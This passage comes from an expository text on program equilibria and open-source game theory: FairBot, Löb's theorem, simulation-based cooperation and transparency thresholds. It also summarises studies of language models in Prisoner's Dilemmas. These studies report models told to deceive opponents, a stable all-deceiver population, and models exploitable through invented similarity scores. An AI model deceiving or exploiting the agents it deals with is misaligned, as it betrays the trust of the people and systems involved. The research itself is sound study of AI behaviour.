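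Conditional commitments can contradict each other. Suppose two shops both advertise a television for $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements, since each price would have to be $50 below the other. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by letting a commitment respond only to the other player's commitment and requiring every pair of commitments to produce a definite pair of moves. For example, each advertisement could contain a posted price and a rule for responding to the other shop's posted price.

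Their folk theorem for two players goes further than Tennenholtz's because it lets the players coordinate on a lottery. In one of their examples, two firms each decide whether to enter a market. A firm that enters alone gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both enter, they get 1 each, and if neither does, they get nothing. When the firms randomise independently, the best equal result is about 2.8 each, because they sometimes both enter and sometimes both stay out. A fair lottery over which firm enters gives each an average of 5. The firms can run this lottery without a referee by each including a number in their commitment. The two numbers together determine which firm enters, and neither firm can bias the result alone. The scheme is voluntary, since either player may ignore it and play the original game.

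### Cooperating because of a proof

CliqueBot compares texts, but a better program would respond to what the other program will do. Barasz and colleagues analyse one called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. FairBot looks for proofs in Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. These axioms can describe programs and proofs because both can be written as numbers. As long as Peano Arithmetic proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while FairBot cooperates.

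Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, though it is harder to see why. Each needs a proof about the other, which seems to require a proof about the other's search for a proof about the first, and so on forever. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, put a version of this problem to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty. About 95% guessed that the searches would find no proof and that the programs would defect.

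Two FairBots cooperate because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It states that if a proof system such as Peano Arithmetic can prove "if X has a proof, then X is true", it can also prove X. A reliable system can therefore prove this if-then statement only for particular sentences, since proving it for every X would let the system prove everything, including falsehoods. "Both FairBots cooperate" is one of those sentences. It follows from their code that if this sentence has a proof, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates and will cooperate too, which makes the sentence true.

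Critch and colleagues outline the usual proof of the theorem, which for two FairBots runs as follows:

1. Construct a sentence S with the meaning "if S has a proof, then both programs cooperate". Logicians have a standard method for building sentences that refer to themselves.
2. Suppose S has a proof. Checking that proof line by line gives a proof that S has a proof. Put this together with S, and the result is a proof that both programs cooperate.
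3. Both programs act on such a proof by cooperating. So if S has a proof, both programs cooperate. But that is what S means, so the argument up to here is a proof of S.
4. Since S now has a proof, and S is true, both programs cooperate.

Peano Arithmetic can express each of these steps, so each FairBot eventually finds the argument and cooperates. The argument uses only the fact that each program cooperates when it finds a proof of cooperation. It doesn't trace one program's search inside the other's, so the regress never starts. The same argument doesn't work for defection, because FairBot defects when it fails to find a proof of cooperation, not when it finds a proof that both will defect.

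Barasz and colleagues show that the argument also works for two FairBots written separately. A proof that the first cooperates makes the second cooperate, and vice versa. A proof that both cooperate therefore makes both cooperate, so Löb's theorem applies as before. An extra space or a different programming language makes no difference, and the programs can often cooperate even if they use different proof systems.

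### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, so it gets 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues think this is a mistake. They use a joke about a cold virus to answer the worry that exploiting a trusting partner would be unkind. The virus could mutate and put you in hospital, but it almost certainly won't, whatever you do. If you value your friends' health, you could describe this as a Prisoner's Dilemma against a virus that always cooperates, but you wouldn't repay the virus by infecting your friends.

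An alternative, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against DefectBot, which always defects. CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets 3. FairBot and another PrudentBot both pass the two tests, so PrudentBot cooperates with them. Like FairBot, PrudentBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

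The test involving DefectBot requires stronger axioms. To prove that FairBot would defect against DefectBot, PrudentBot has to show that FairBot will never find a proof that DefectBot cooperates. It never will if Peano Arithmetic is consistent, but Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore runs this test in Peano Arithmetic with an added axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent.

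No program, including PrudentBot, can be the best against every opponent. For any program, someone could write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with all others. Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that it can prove would cooperate with DefectBot. CooperateBot does better against TrollBot than FairBot or PrudentBot do. Barasz and colleagues expect such opponents to be rare in practice but have no formal standard that would justify ignoring them.

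### Programs that have to stop searching

FairBot may search forever, so nobody could run it as defined. Critch and colleagues study a version called DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), which considers only proofs of up to k characters and defects if it finds none. They also study its mirror image, CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect.

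The limit on proof length can change the result even against a simple opponent. When k is 10, CupodBot cooperates with DefectBot and gets 0, because no proof about DefectBot fits in ten characters. When k is a billion, CupodBot finds a proof and defects.

The ordinary form of Löb's theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs. *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2019) proved a version that does, which implies that two DupocBots cooperate once k is large enough. The proof assumed that a system can verify its own proofs using proofs of reasonable length. Duclaux and colleagues proved a sufficient bound on this length for one specific system, and checked the whole argument by computer in the proof language Lean. Proving the bound took about 96,000 of their 159,000 lines, most of which AI models wrote.

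Nobody has worked out how large k must be. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists this as an open problem and suggests starting with two simple programs and finding the smallest k at which they cooperate. The search can also be slow, because a program that tries every possible text in alphabetical order needs time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues answer that the theorem holds whatever the order of the search, so programmers could have both programs try the known proof first. The programs would then cooperate almost at once.

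The programs also do not need to be certain of each other's moves. Critch and colleagues describe a program that cooperates with probability q if it can prove that the other will cooperate with probability at least q. When two of these programs meet and k is large, the probability that both cooperate is at least 2q − 1. For q = 0.9, this lower bound is 80%, or 81% if their random choices are independent.

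### Pairings that surprise people

Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though CupodBot seems more cooperative than DupocBot. CupodBot cooperates by default and never defects against a program that cooperates with it. But a proof that both CupodBots will defect would cause both to defect, so Löb's theorem guarantees that such a proof exists. The table shows the results when k is large.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | DupocBot | CupodBot |
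|---|---|---|---|---|
| DupocBot | both cooperate | both defect | both cooperate | only CupodBot cooperates |
| CupodBot | both cooperate | both defect | only CupodBot cooperates | both defect |

Critch and colleagues think that two institutions, like some programs, might cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to be sure that it will defect. If they opened their records to each other, each could become confident that the other would defect, and both would then defect. Institutions that cooperate once they are confident that the other will cooperate would benefit from the same openness. The theorems concern programs that act on formal proofs, so they apply to institutions only by analogy.

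Another of their programs, CIMCIC, cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, then you will cooperate". Two copies of CIMCIC cooperate with each other when k is large, although one might expect them to wait for each other forever. CIMCIC also cooperates with DupocBot.

The counterpart, DIMCID, defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, then you will defect". Duclaux and colleagues show that for large k it defects against every program, contrary to the earlier belief that it would cooperate with CooperateBot. If DIMCID has a proof of its condition, it defects, so "I cooperate" is false, and in logic a conditional with a false first half is true. A proof of the condition would therefore make the condition true, whatever the other program does. By Löb's theorem, the proof exists, and DIMCID always finds it.

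Critch and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that DupocBot defects against CupodBot while CupodBot cooperates, which would give DupocBot 3 and CupodBot 0. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, but this symmetry doesn't prove that they make opposite moves. The swap changes only the programs. The proof system might still treat the two words differently, so that one program's search succeeds while the other's fails.

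Duclaux and colleagues have since closed this gap with a proof system that treats the two moves alike. Its axioms state that one of the moves has the code number 0 and the other has 1, but not which is which. Swapping the two moves throughout any valid proof then gives another valid proof of the same length. The result follows in four steps:

1. Swap the moves in both programs. Every search then succeeds or fails exactly as its counterpart did before, so each program's final move is also swapped.
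2. Swapping turns DupocBot into CupodBot and CupodBot into DupocBot, so the result is the original match with the players' seats exchanged.
3. CupodBot's move in that match must therefore be the opposite of DupocBot's. One cooperates and the other defects.
4. DupocBot can't be the one that cooperates, because it does so only after proving that its opponent will cooperate, and the system proves only true statements. So DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

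Unlike the results from Löb's theorem, this one holds for every k, however small. Lean has checked it too. It applies to Duclaux and colleagues' proof system. A system that treated the two moves differently would need a separate argument.

They also built a PrudentBot with a limit on proof length, which Critch and colleagues had asked for. Its behaviour against itself and against DupocBot depends on an open question in logic. PrudentBot has to prove that another program's search will fail, but proving that no proof of up to k characters exists may take more than k characters. If a short enough proof of this exists, PrudentBot cooperates with both programs. Otherwise, it and its opponent both defect.

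### Running the other program

A program can also predict its opponent by running it. Cooper and colleagues prefer this approach when the opponent is hard to analyse, such as a large neural network, because it may be impossible to prove anything useful about it. The simplest version runs the opponent and copies its move. But if two such programs play each other, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and neither reaches a decision.

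Caspar Oesterheld's solution, from 2019, is a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs the opponent against itself and copies the result. Suppose ε is 0.1, so that a program cooperates outright if it draws a random number below 0.1. One run might go as follows:

1. Alice's program draws 0.62, so it runs a copy of Bob's program.
2. The copy of Bob's program draws 0.35, so it runs a copy of Alice's program.
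3. The copy of Alice's program draws 0.04 and cooperates outright.
4. The copy of Bob's program copies this move, and then Alice's program does too, so Alice's program cooperates.

Bob's program goes through the same process with its own random numbers. However long the chain is, the innermost program cooperates and every other program copies it, so both players always end up cooperating. A forum post, *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, points out that each call leads to 1 − ε further calls on average. Counting the first, the expected number of calls is

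1 + (1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + … = 1/ε,

which is 10 when ε is 0.1. About one run in 200 takes more than 50 calls.

Unlike FairBot, this program can be exploited. It cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so DefectBot averages 3ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε. When ε is 0.1, that is 1.2, well below the 2 that DefectBot's owner could have got by submitting Oesterheld's program. With these payoffs, defecting only some of the time also averages less than 2, as long as ε is below one half. Reducing ε to 0.01 would lower DefectBot's average to 1.02 but raise the expected number of calls to 100.

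Long chains of simulation are a problem if the opponent has a time limit. The forum post describes BudgetBot, which runs its opponent for up to one second, copies the opponent's move if the run finishes in time, and otherwise defects. BudgetBot would cooperate with Oesterheld's program given enough time, but may defect because the simulation takes too long. Programs that search for proofs can likewise reach their search limit before they find the proof they need.

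### What simulation can and cannot sustain

One simulation may not be enough to deter occasional cheating. In a trust game from Cooper and colleagues, an investor can keep $3 or send it to a manager, who then has $6. A fair manager returns $4 and keeps $2, while a greedy one keeps all $6. Suppose the investor's program runs the manager's program once and sends the money only if the simulated manager is fair. A manager whose program is greedy 25% of the time receives the money 75% of the time and averages $2.25, which is more than the $2 it would get by always being fair.

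Cooper and colleagues solve this by having the investor's program run the manager's program twice, with independent random numbers, and send the money only if the manager's program is fair both times. The same manager now gets the money only 56% of the time and averages $1.69. A manager that is greedy with probability q averages (1 − q)² × (2 + 4q), which is highest, at $2, when q = 0. The manager's best response is therefore to always be fair, and the investor gets $4.

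With three or more players, Oesterheld's program usually can't run all the others. If ε is 0.1 and the program otherwise runs two opponents, each call leads to 1.8 further calls on average, so the number of calls grows instead of falling to zero. The program could run one opponent chosen at random, but if that opponent defected, the program might be unable to distinguish an unprovoked defection from punishment of another player.

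Cooper and colleagues propose a program that chooses a limit on simulation depth before it runs any other program. It draws random numbers until one falls below ε, and its limit is the number of draws before that one. It then runs the other programs with lower limits, and a program whose limit is zero moves without running any others. The process therefore ends however many players there are, and it resembles a repeated game in which each program can respond to the others' moves in earlier rounds and punish a defection. Storing the results to avoid repeating simulations keeps the expected running time finite.

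Cooper and colleagues prove that, if all the programs can read the same random numbers, this method can sustain any payoffs available to the players, including those that require a shared lottery, provided that each player gets strictly more than its minimax payoff. This is nearly the full range of payoffs that a folk theorem could cover.

Some of these outcomes are impossible without shared random numbers. In one example, three pirates have 30 gold pieces, and each gets 10 if they all cooperate. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. One lawyer has no effect on a defector, so the only good defence is for both of the other pirates to hire lawyers, which gives everyone 9.

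Suppose the first pirate's program uses its private random numbers to defect 75% of the time. Each of the other two programs detects the defection in at most 75% of its runs. Their random numbers are independent, so both detect it and hire lawyers in only about 56% of cases. If they respond this way, the first pirate averages 10.75 pieces, more than the 10 from cooperating. Cooper and colleagues prove that no program in a broad class that relies on simulation can make full cooperation stable here. With shared random numbers, the other two programs could detect the defection at the same time.

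### Someone still has to choose the programs

Letting programs read each other adds good outcomes, but mutual defection remains a program equilibrium. If both players submit DefectBot, neither can gain by switching, because DefectBot defects whatever it reads. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that any equilibrium of the original game in which nobody randomises is also an equilibrium of the program game.

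To see which outcome might emerge, Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight kinds of program, in which the kinds that earned more than average became more common. Every population that started from a random mixture ended up cooperating fully. This result depends on which programs are available. With ten kinds, 97.5% of the populations reached full cooperation. The outcomes of two pairings among the original eight kinds also depend on the open question about proof length. If the answer is the opposite of what the simulation assumed, 95.9% of the populations with eight kinds reach full cooperation.

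Players who choose their programs separately can fail to cooperate even if both want to. If one submits CliqueBot and the other submits DupocBot, CliqueBot defects because the texts differ, and DupocBot defects because it can't prove that CliqueBot will cooperate, so each player gets 1. Critch and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to treat designers as being in equilibrium if they can't foresee how their programs will behave. Predicting that behavior can be hard even for a program of a few lines, as their own error about DIMCID shows.

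Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that a perfectly reliable exchange of source code is artificial, and they don't claim their results show that rational agents will cooperate in real one-shot dilemmas. A player who replaces DupocBot with DefectBot after the other program has finished reading gets 3 instead of 2. The hitchhiker faces the same temptation in town, and submitting a program removes this temptation only if the player can no longer change the code.

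## The Prisoner's Dilemma when each player knows only part of how the other decides

DupocBot can cooperate safely because it reads its opponent's complete code, but few players know that much about each other. Duclaux and colleagues also studied which kinds of partial knowledge can sustain cooperation and proved that some can't, however detailed.

### Changing a move without being noticed

A player has *undetectable deviations* if it can always swap its program for one that looks the same to the opponent but makes whatever move the player wants. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the program game collapses to the ordinary game. As long as nobody randomises, every program equilibrium then leads to moves that were already a Nash equilibrium without programs. The proof is short:

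1. Suppose two programs are in equilibrium, but one player would do better with a different move if the opponent's move stayed the same.
2. That player has a replacement program that makes the better move and looks the same to the opponent.
3. The opponent's program gets the same information as before, so it makes the same move as before.
4. The replacement therefore pays more, so the two programs were not in equilibrium after all.

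In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves mutual defection as the only equilibrium. The result holds even if only one player can deviate undetectably. By the same argument, that player always defects in equilibrium, so the other does better by submitting DefectBot than by cooperating.

Suppose a player can watch the other side's program play 100 practice games, but the program can tell a practice game from the real one. Its owner could submit a program that cooperates in all 100 and then defects in the real game. Watching another thousand practice games wouldn't help. Knowing the program's author or programming language doesn't help either if the same author could have written a defecting program in that language. Similarly, if a hitchhiker can lie without blushing, the driver can't tell from the hitchhiker's face what he plans to do.

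### How much transparency cooperation needs

Duclaux and colleagues use simulation to study the cases between full knowledge and useless knowledge. They use the same eight programs as before, but give each program a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. The belief assigns a probability to each of the eight, with higher probabilities for those that most resemble the real opponent. A program adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with if it were sure of facing them. It cooperates if the total reaches a fixed level, which Duclaux and colleagues call its *caution*. With caution 0.8, a program cooperates if the total is 85% and defects if it is 75%.

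Transparency here is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes on average. At 0, the information does nothing to narrow down which of the eight programs the opponent is, and at 1 it identifies the opponent exactly. At 0.48, about as much uncertainty remains as with three equally likely candidates. Resemblance can mean making the same moves against the same opponents or having similar code.

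The payoffs are 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating with a defector. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation is an equilibrium.

| Caution | Resemblance in behaviour | Resemblance in code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
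| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

When caution is 0.8 and players' information is about behaviour, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reaches it. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium above this threshold, but no simulated population ends up there. Below it, nearly all populations end up defecting, except in three narrow ranges of transparency where they cycle without settling.

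The change is abrupt because each program follows an all-or-nothing rule. A slight rise in transparency can lift a program's total from just under 80% to just over it, which switches the program from defecting to cooperating. Low caution makes cooperation easier, but it also removes DupocBot's guarantee against exploitation. A version of DupocBot with caution 0.8 will cooperate despite a 20% chance that its opponent is a defector.

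Caution 1 requires full transparency because the beliefs Duclaux and colleagues construct give every candidate program some probability, however small, until transparency reaches 1. A program that cooperates only when it is certain therefore cannot rule out DefectBot before then. Information that ruled out every defector would be enough for such a program, even if several cooperators remained possible. The exact thresholds are therefore specific to these eight programs and these beliefs. They also depend on the open question about proof length. If the simulations assume the wrong answer, high transparency still produces full cooperation, but at the higher caution levels cooperation appears, disappears and reappears as transparency rises.

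### Cooperating with someone who thinks alike

Two players may know nothing about each other's programs except that they reason in similar ways. In *Metamagical Themas* (1985), Douglas Hofstadter called reasoning that takes this similarity into account *superrationality*. Players in the same position who reason alike will probably reach the same decision, so each should choose the option that is best if everyone chooses it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that option is to cooperate. This extends the argument for cooperating with an exact twin to players who are only similar, which raises the question of how similar they have to be.

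In 2023, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues studied a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that a causal decision theorist can accept. Each player submits a policy, and before choosing a move, each policy receives a single number measuring how different the two policies are. Suppose both players submit "cooperate if the difference is at most 0.1, and otherwise defect". A player who switches to always defecting raises the difference above 0.1, so the other policy defects too, which keeps cooperation stable. If always defecting could produce a difference of only 0.05, the other policy would still cooperate, so the player could defect undetected and cooperation would fail.

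In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) consider players who learn a similarity score before they choose. Their choices don't affect the score, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Cooperation then depends on acausal reasoning, and the paper defines a different kind of equilibrium to allow for it.

In a *similarity equilibrium*, both players use the same strategy and neither expects to gain by switching. A player who considers switching assumes that the other will make the same switch with probability b, called the similarity, and will otherwise keep its current strategy. If b is 0, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. If b is 1, the players must be using whichever strategy is best for them when both use it.

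With the payoffs 3, 2, 0 and −1, both kinds of stability change at the same similarity:

- If both players cooperate, each gets 2. A player who switches to defecting gets 0 if the other switches too and 3 if not, which averages b × 0 + (1 − b) × 3 = 3 − 3b. Cooperation is stable if 2 ≥ 3 − 3b, that is, if b ≥ 1/3.
- If both players defect, each gets 0. A player who switches to cooperating gets 2 if the other switches too and −1 if not, which averages 2b − (1 − b) = 3b − 1. This is more than 0 if b > 1/3, so defection is then unstable.

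Cooperation therefore becomes stable, and defection unstable, at a similarity of 1/3. The two thresholds coincide because defecting gains a player 1 whether the other cooperates or defects. They can differ in a Prisoner's Dilemma where this gain depends on what the other player does.

A similarity of 1/3 corresponds to a prediction that is right 2/3 of the time, not 1/3. Suppose the other player copies my choice with probability b and otherwise chooses independently of me. Averaged over my two options, its choice then matches mine with probability b + (1 − b)/2 = (1 + b)/2, which is 2/3 when b = 1/3. With these payoffs, Brams and Kilgour's formula also starts to favour cooperation at an accuracy of 2/3.

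Kundu and colleagues offer the similarity equilibrium as a description of how language models decide, and leave open whether a rational agent should follow it. A causal decision theorist would still defect, however similar the players are. A similarity equilibrium also doesn't always exist. One variant of rock-paper-scissors has none for any b strictly between 0 and 1.

### What language models do with a similarity score

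Kundu and colleagues tested nine language models on a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, for which the same calculation gives a threshold of 1/2. They told each model how similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own, as a percentage, and explained that this meant how similarly the two reason about the same strategic problem. They also said that each agent was trying to maximise its own points. They varied the percentage from 0 to 100 in steps of ten and took ten samples for each decision.

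When the instructions didn't mention similarity, eight of the nine models defected essentially every time. The exception was GPT-4o, the oldest, which chose more or less at random in every condition. The other eight responded to the score in three ways:

- Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. They reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.
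- GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity, in 70% of cases, and its cooperation then fell back to zero as similarity rose further.

At 100% similarity, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that both players think identically and that defecting is dominant, so both will defect. Neither causal nor evidential decision theory fits its pattern of cooperating at 80% and defecting at 100%. A causal decision theorist would defect at both levels, and an evidential decision theorist who cooperates at 80% has even more reason to cooperate at 100%.

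### Reasoning about prediction, or reacting to words?

The six models that moved from defection to cooperation may have predicted what the other agent would probably do, or they may have reacted to being told that it was similar to them. Changing the payoffs helps to separate these explanations. When Kundu and colleagues raised the reward for mutual cooperation from 2 to 5, and the payoff for exploiting a cooperator from 3 to 6, the calculated similarity threshold fell from 50% to 20%. With rewards of 10 and 11, it fell to 10%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then almost always cooperated once similarity reached a level between 10% and 30%. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 leaves the threshold unchanged, and it had little effect on the models' choices. A reaction to the word "similar" alone would not explain these results.

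The models' written reasoning is consistent with this. Kundu and colleagues had another model classify the reasons given. Maximizing one's own payoff was an important reason throughout, while concern for the players' total payoff was mostly absent. Superrational arguments became more common as similarity rose, appearing in up to 96% of responses. Some responses included an explicit derivation of the 50% threshold, and Gemini, with its reasoning effort set to high, switched sharply at about that point.

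Most models assumed that the other agent would defect if it failed to make the same choice, which gives a threshold of 50%. A few assumed that it would do the opposite of whatever they did, which raises the threshold to 75%. One response from Claude Haiku at 80% similarity used the second assumption, comparing expected payoffs of 1.6 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting. This disagreement may partly explain why full cooperation appeared only between 60% and 80%.

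Other results are harder to explain as careful reasoning. When the instructions gave the same information as the percentage by which the agents were "different" instead of "similar", Gemma cooperated only if the difference was 0%, and Claude Haiku stopped cooperating altogether. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when told only that a similarity score existed but was not available.

A game with three players also produced less cooperation than the calculation supports. Each player could contribute one point to a pool, which grew by half and was then divided equally. A contributor loses half a point on its own contribution and gains half a point for each other player who contributes. It should therefore contribute if at least one of the others would follow on average, which again means a similarity of 50% or more. Gemini contributed at high rates from 60% similarity upwards. But DeepSeek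 never contributed more than 42% of the time, Gemma contributed only at 100% similarity, and Claude Haiku never contributed. Kundu and colleagues point out that at 50% similarity there is only a 25% chance that both of the others follow. The models may have relied on this figure, but it is the wrong one to use in this game because the payoff depends on the average number of contributors.

The clearest evidence against careful reasoning is how the models responded to random similarity scores. Kundu and colleagues told five of the models which test the score came from. In two conditions, an outside process had tossed coins or rolled dice for each agent, and the score was the rate at which the two random sequences matched. The instructions said that the process ignored anything the agents wrote, and asked the models to think hard about how much the test mattered. Gemini and Claude Haiku still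 cooperated when the score was high. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised these scores as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. The models also responded to scores from a questionnaire about career interests, with items such as driving a bus, much as they did to scores from questions about Newcomb's problem.

These models may still have taken prediction into account. Even in the random conditions, the instructions said that the other agent's decision-making was, for example, 90% similar. A model that believed this would be reasoning correctly if it cooperated, but it should have questioned the claim, because matching coin tosses are no evidence of similar thinking. Overall, the results suggest that several models can work out what a stated correlation implies but are poor at judging whether it exists. Another player could easily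 exploit them by inventing a high similarity score and then defecting. People can make a similar mistake. Kundu and colleagues cite a 2004 study in which people were more helpful to strangers who supposedly shared their birthday.

They also cite a 2026 study in which Za, Panos and Cuheln told models whether the other player would reach the same conclusion. Cooperation depended on this information, not on whether the other player was the same model. This supports the view that models respond to what they are told about shared reasoning rather than to a feeling of kinship. Kundu and colleagues chose mostly inexpensive models, so stronger ones may behave differently. They also mention Anthropic's 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.7, which confirmed the earlier finding that more capable models lean towards EDT.

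### Scores based on real answers

A similarity score is worth acting on only if someone has measured it. Kundu and colleagues compared the answers of five models on four tests. The models' agreement was between 62% and 99% on moral dilemmas, personality questions and Newcomb-like problems, but much lower on a very hard academic exam. They also asked the models to rate how similar another model was, based on its answers and explanations, and these ratings were high even for the exam.

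The models then used these scores when playing a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 1 for mutual defection and 2 for mutual cooperation. The average payoff was 1.73 when the score measured agreement on moral dilemmas, 1.43 for agreement on Newcomb-like problems and 1.02 for agreement on the exam. The exam average rose to 1.62 when the models' own judgments about the exam answers replaced the measured agreement.

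A higher average doesn't mean the score was a good predictor. GPT-5.4 mini also got high similarity scores with the other models, but it defected at every level of similarity in the main experiment. A model that cooperates with it because their answers to moral dilemmas match would probably get 0.

Agreement rates also overstate the similarity that matters for the calculation, because some agreement happens by chance. Two agents who answer two-option questions at random agree about half the time. By the formula above, 70% agreement corresponds to a b of only 40%, which is below the threshold for cooperating in this game. The instructions gave the models the agreement rate expected by chance but left the correction to them.

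### Models that read each other's strategies

A player who can read the other's strategy doesn't need to rely on resemblance to predict what the other will do. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can predict behaviour from code. They gave models 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers had removed comments and revealing program names, and 84% of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

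This test is easier than playing a program game, because the opponent is fixed and very simple. So Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages of ten rounds each. A program could read its opponent's code while it ran, and before writing a new program, each copy could study the one its opponent had used in the previous stage.

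The programs used the opponent's code most in the first stage and far less afterwards. Still, more than 90% of the later programs showed some reaction to what the opponent had submitted before. The models were now predicting the opponent themselves instead of leaving this to their programs. They studied the opponent between stages and then wrote programs that mostly responded to past moves. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, these programs became simpler over time and came to resemble tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

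Tit for tat works because the players meet again, so these results don't show that models would cooperate by reading each other's code in a dilemma played once. They do suggest that deception gave little advantage, since models told to deceive their opponents did not score much higher than those opponents. But when Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to simulate a changing population, an all-deceiver population was stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, as was an all-cooperator one.

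Code can be a poor way to show a strategy. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, recalls a 2013 tournament in which programs could read each other's source code, but the top three ignored their opponents' code and moved at random. In Glass's game, the strategies are short texts in plain English. One player, the dictator, has 60 units and either shares them equally or takes them all, and the recipient has no say. A language model reads both players' strategies and decides what the dictator's strategy implies for this recipient. Glass assumes that each extra unit is worth less than the one before, so that the recipient gains about five times as much value from a share as the dictator loses by giving it.

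Each of nine strategies played all nine, including itself, in both roles. "Mirror", which shares if and only if the recipient would share with it, came first. The strategy that always takes came last, because only the strategy that always shares, which came second to last, shared with it. In this game the displayed text determines the move, so nobody can display one strategy and follow another. Conditional sharing can therefore benefit the player who uses it.

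The language models in this tournament only interpreted strategies, so the ranking shows which of these nine texts did well against the others, not what a model would choose for itself. The interpreter still had to choose an outcome when Mirror met itself, because "Share if the other would share with me" is consistent with both sharing and with both taking. Löb's theorem implies that two DupocBots cooperate, but nothing in Mirror's text determines whether two Mirrors do. Claude Opus 4.6 ruled that they share. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 agreed with 79 and 78 of its 81 rulings, respectively, and the disagreements concerned other pairs. Glass attributes the outcome to the interpreter and not to the strategy, and an interpreter that made the opposite ruling would have two Mirrors take everything from each other.

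## Chicken and the division of ten dollars against a player who can predict you

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program that foresees a defection can respond well by defecting too. But in Chicken, the best reply to an aggressive opponent is to give way, so a player who can foresee aggression may do worse than one who can't.

### Chicken against a predictor

Two drivers race towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Each driver most wants to go straight while the other swerves, and least wants a crash. The predicted driver's payoff comes first in each cell.

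| | Predictor swerves | Predictor goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted driver swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Predicted driver goes straight | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

When neither driver can predict the other, Chicken has two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight. In a third, each driver tosses a fair coin to decide and gets an average payoff of 2.5.

Now suppose one driver forecasts the other with accuracy p and gives its best response to the forecast. By the prediction-game formula, the predicted driver's expected payoffs are:

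- for going straight: 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p
- for swerving: 2p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − p

The predicted driver does better by going straight when p is above 1/2. If the predictor is perfect, that driver goes straight and gets 4, while the predictor swerves and gets 2.

The threshold rises if a crash is worse. If each driver's payoff from a crash is −10 instead of 1, going straight is worth 4p − 10(1 − p) = 14p − 10. This is more than 3 − p, the value of swerving, only when p is above 13/15, or about 87%. If the predictor is right 85% of the time, the other driver therefore swerves and the predictor averages 3.85. If its accuracy improves to 90%, the other driver goes straight, one meeting in ten ends in a crash, and the predictor averages only 0.8.

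In Chicken, going straight is the driver's best response to a predictor who has decided to swerve, so unlike the agent in Newcomb's problem, he has no incentive to switch after the forecast. A causal decision theorist will do whatever he is confident the predictor expects him to do, so under CDT the result depends on his starting beliefs. Under EDT, he should go straight whenever p is above the threshold. Brams and Kilgour give a similar rule for any two-player game with several equilibria in which nobody randomises. Against a perfect predictor, the predicted player should play its part in the equilibrium it prefers.

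Foresight hurts the predictor in Chicken only because the predictor would rather give way than crash. Many analysts have described the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as a game of Chicken. On that reading, a Soviet Union that expected the United States to foresee its choice should have kept its missiles in Cuba, and the United States should have stopped at a naval blockade. Brams and Kilgour argue from statements by John and Robert Kennedy that the United States would have preferred an air strike to leaving the missiles in place. In their table, the Soviet Union gets 1 from keeping the missiles if the United States foresees it and 4 if not, and gets 3 from withdrawing them if the United States foresees it and 2 if not. Withdrawing is then better when p, the probability that the United States predicts correctly, is above 1/2. Chicken has the same threshold, but there accurate prediction favours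 standing firm. The rankings are a reconstruction, and the real crisis was a series of moves and messages, so the example is more useful as an illustration of the model than as a test of it.

### The paradox of omniscience

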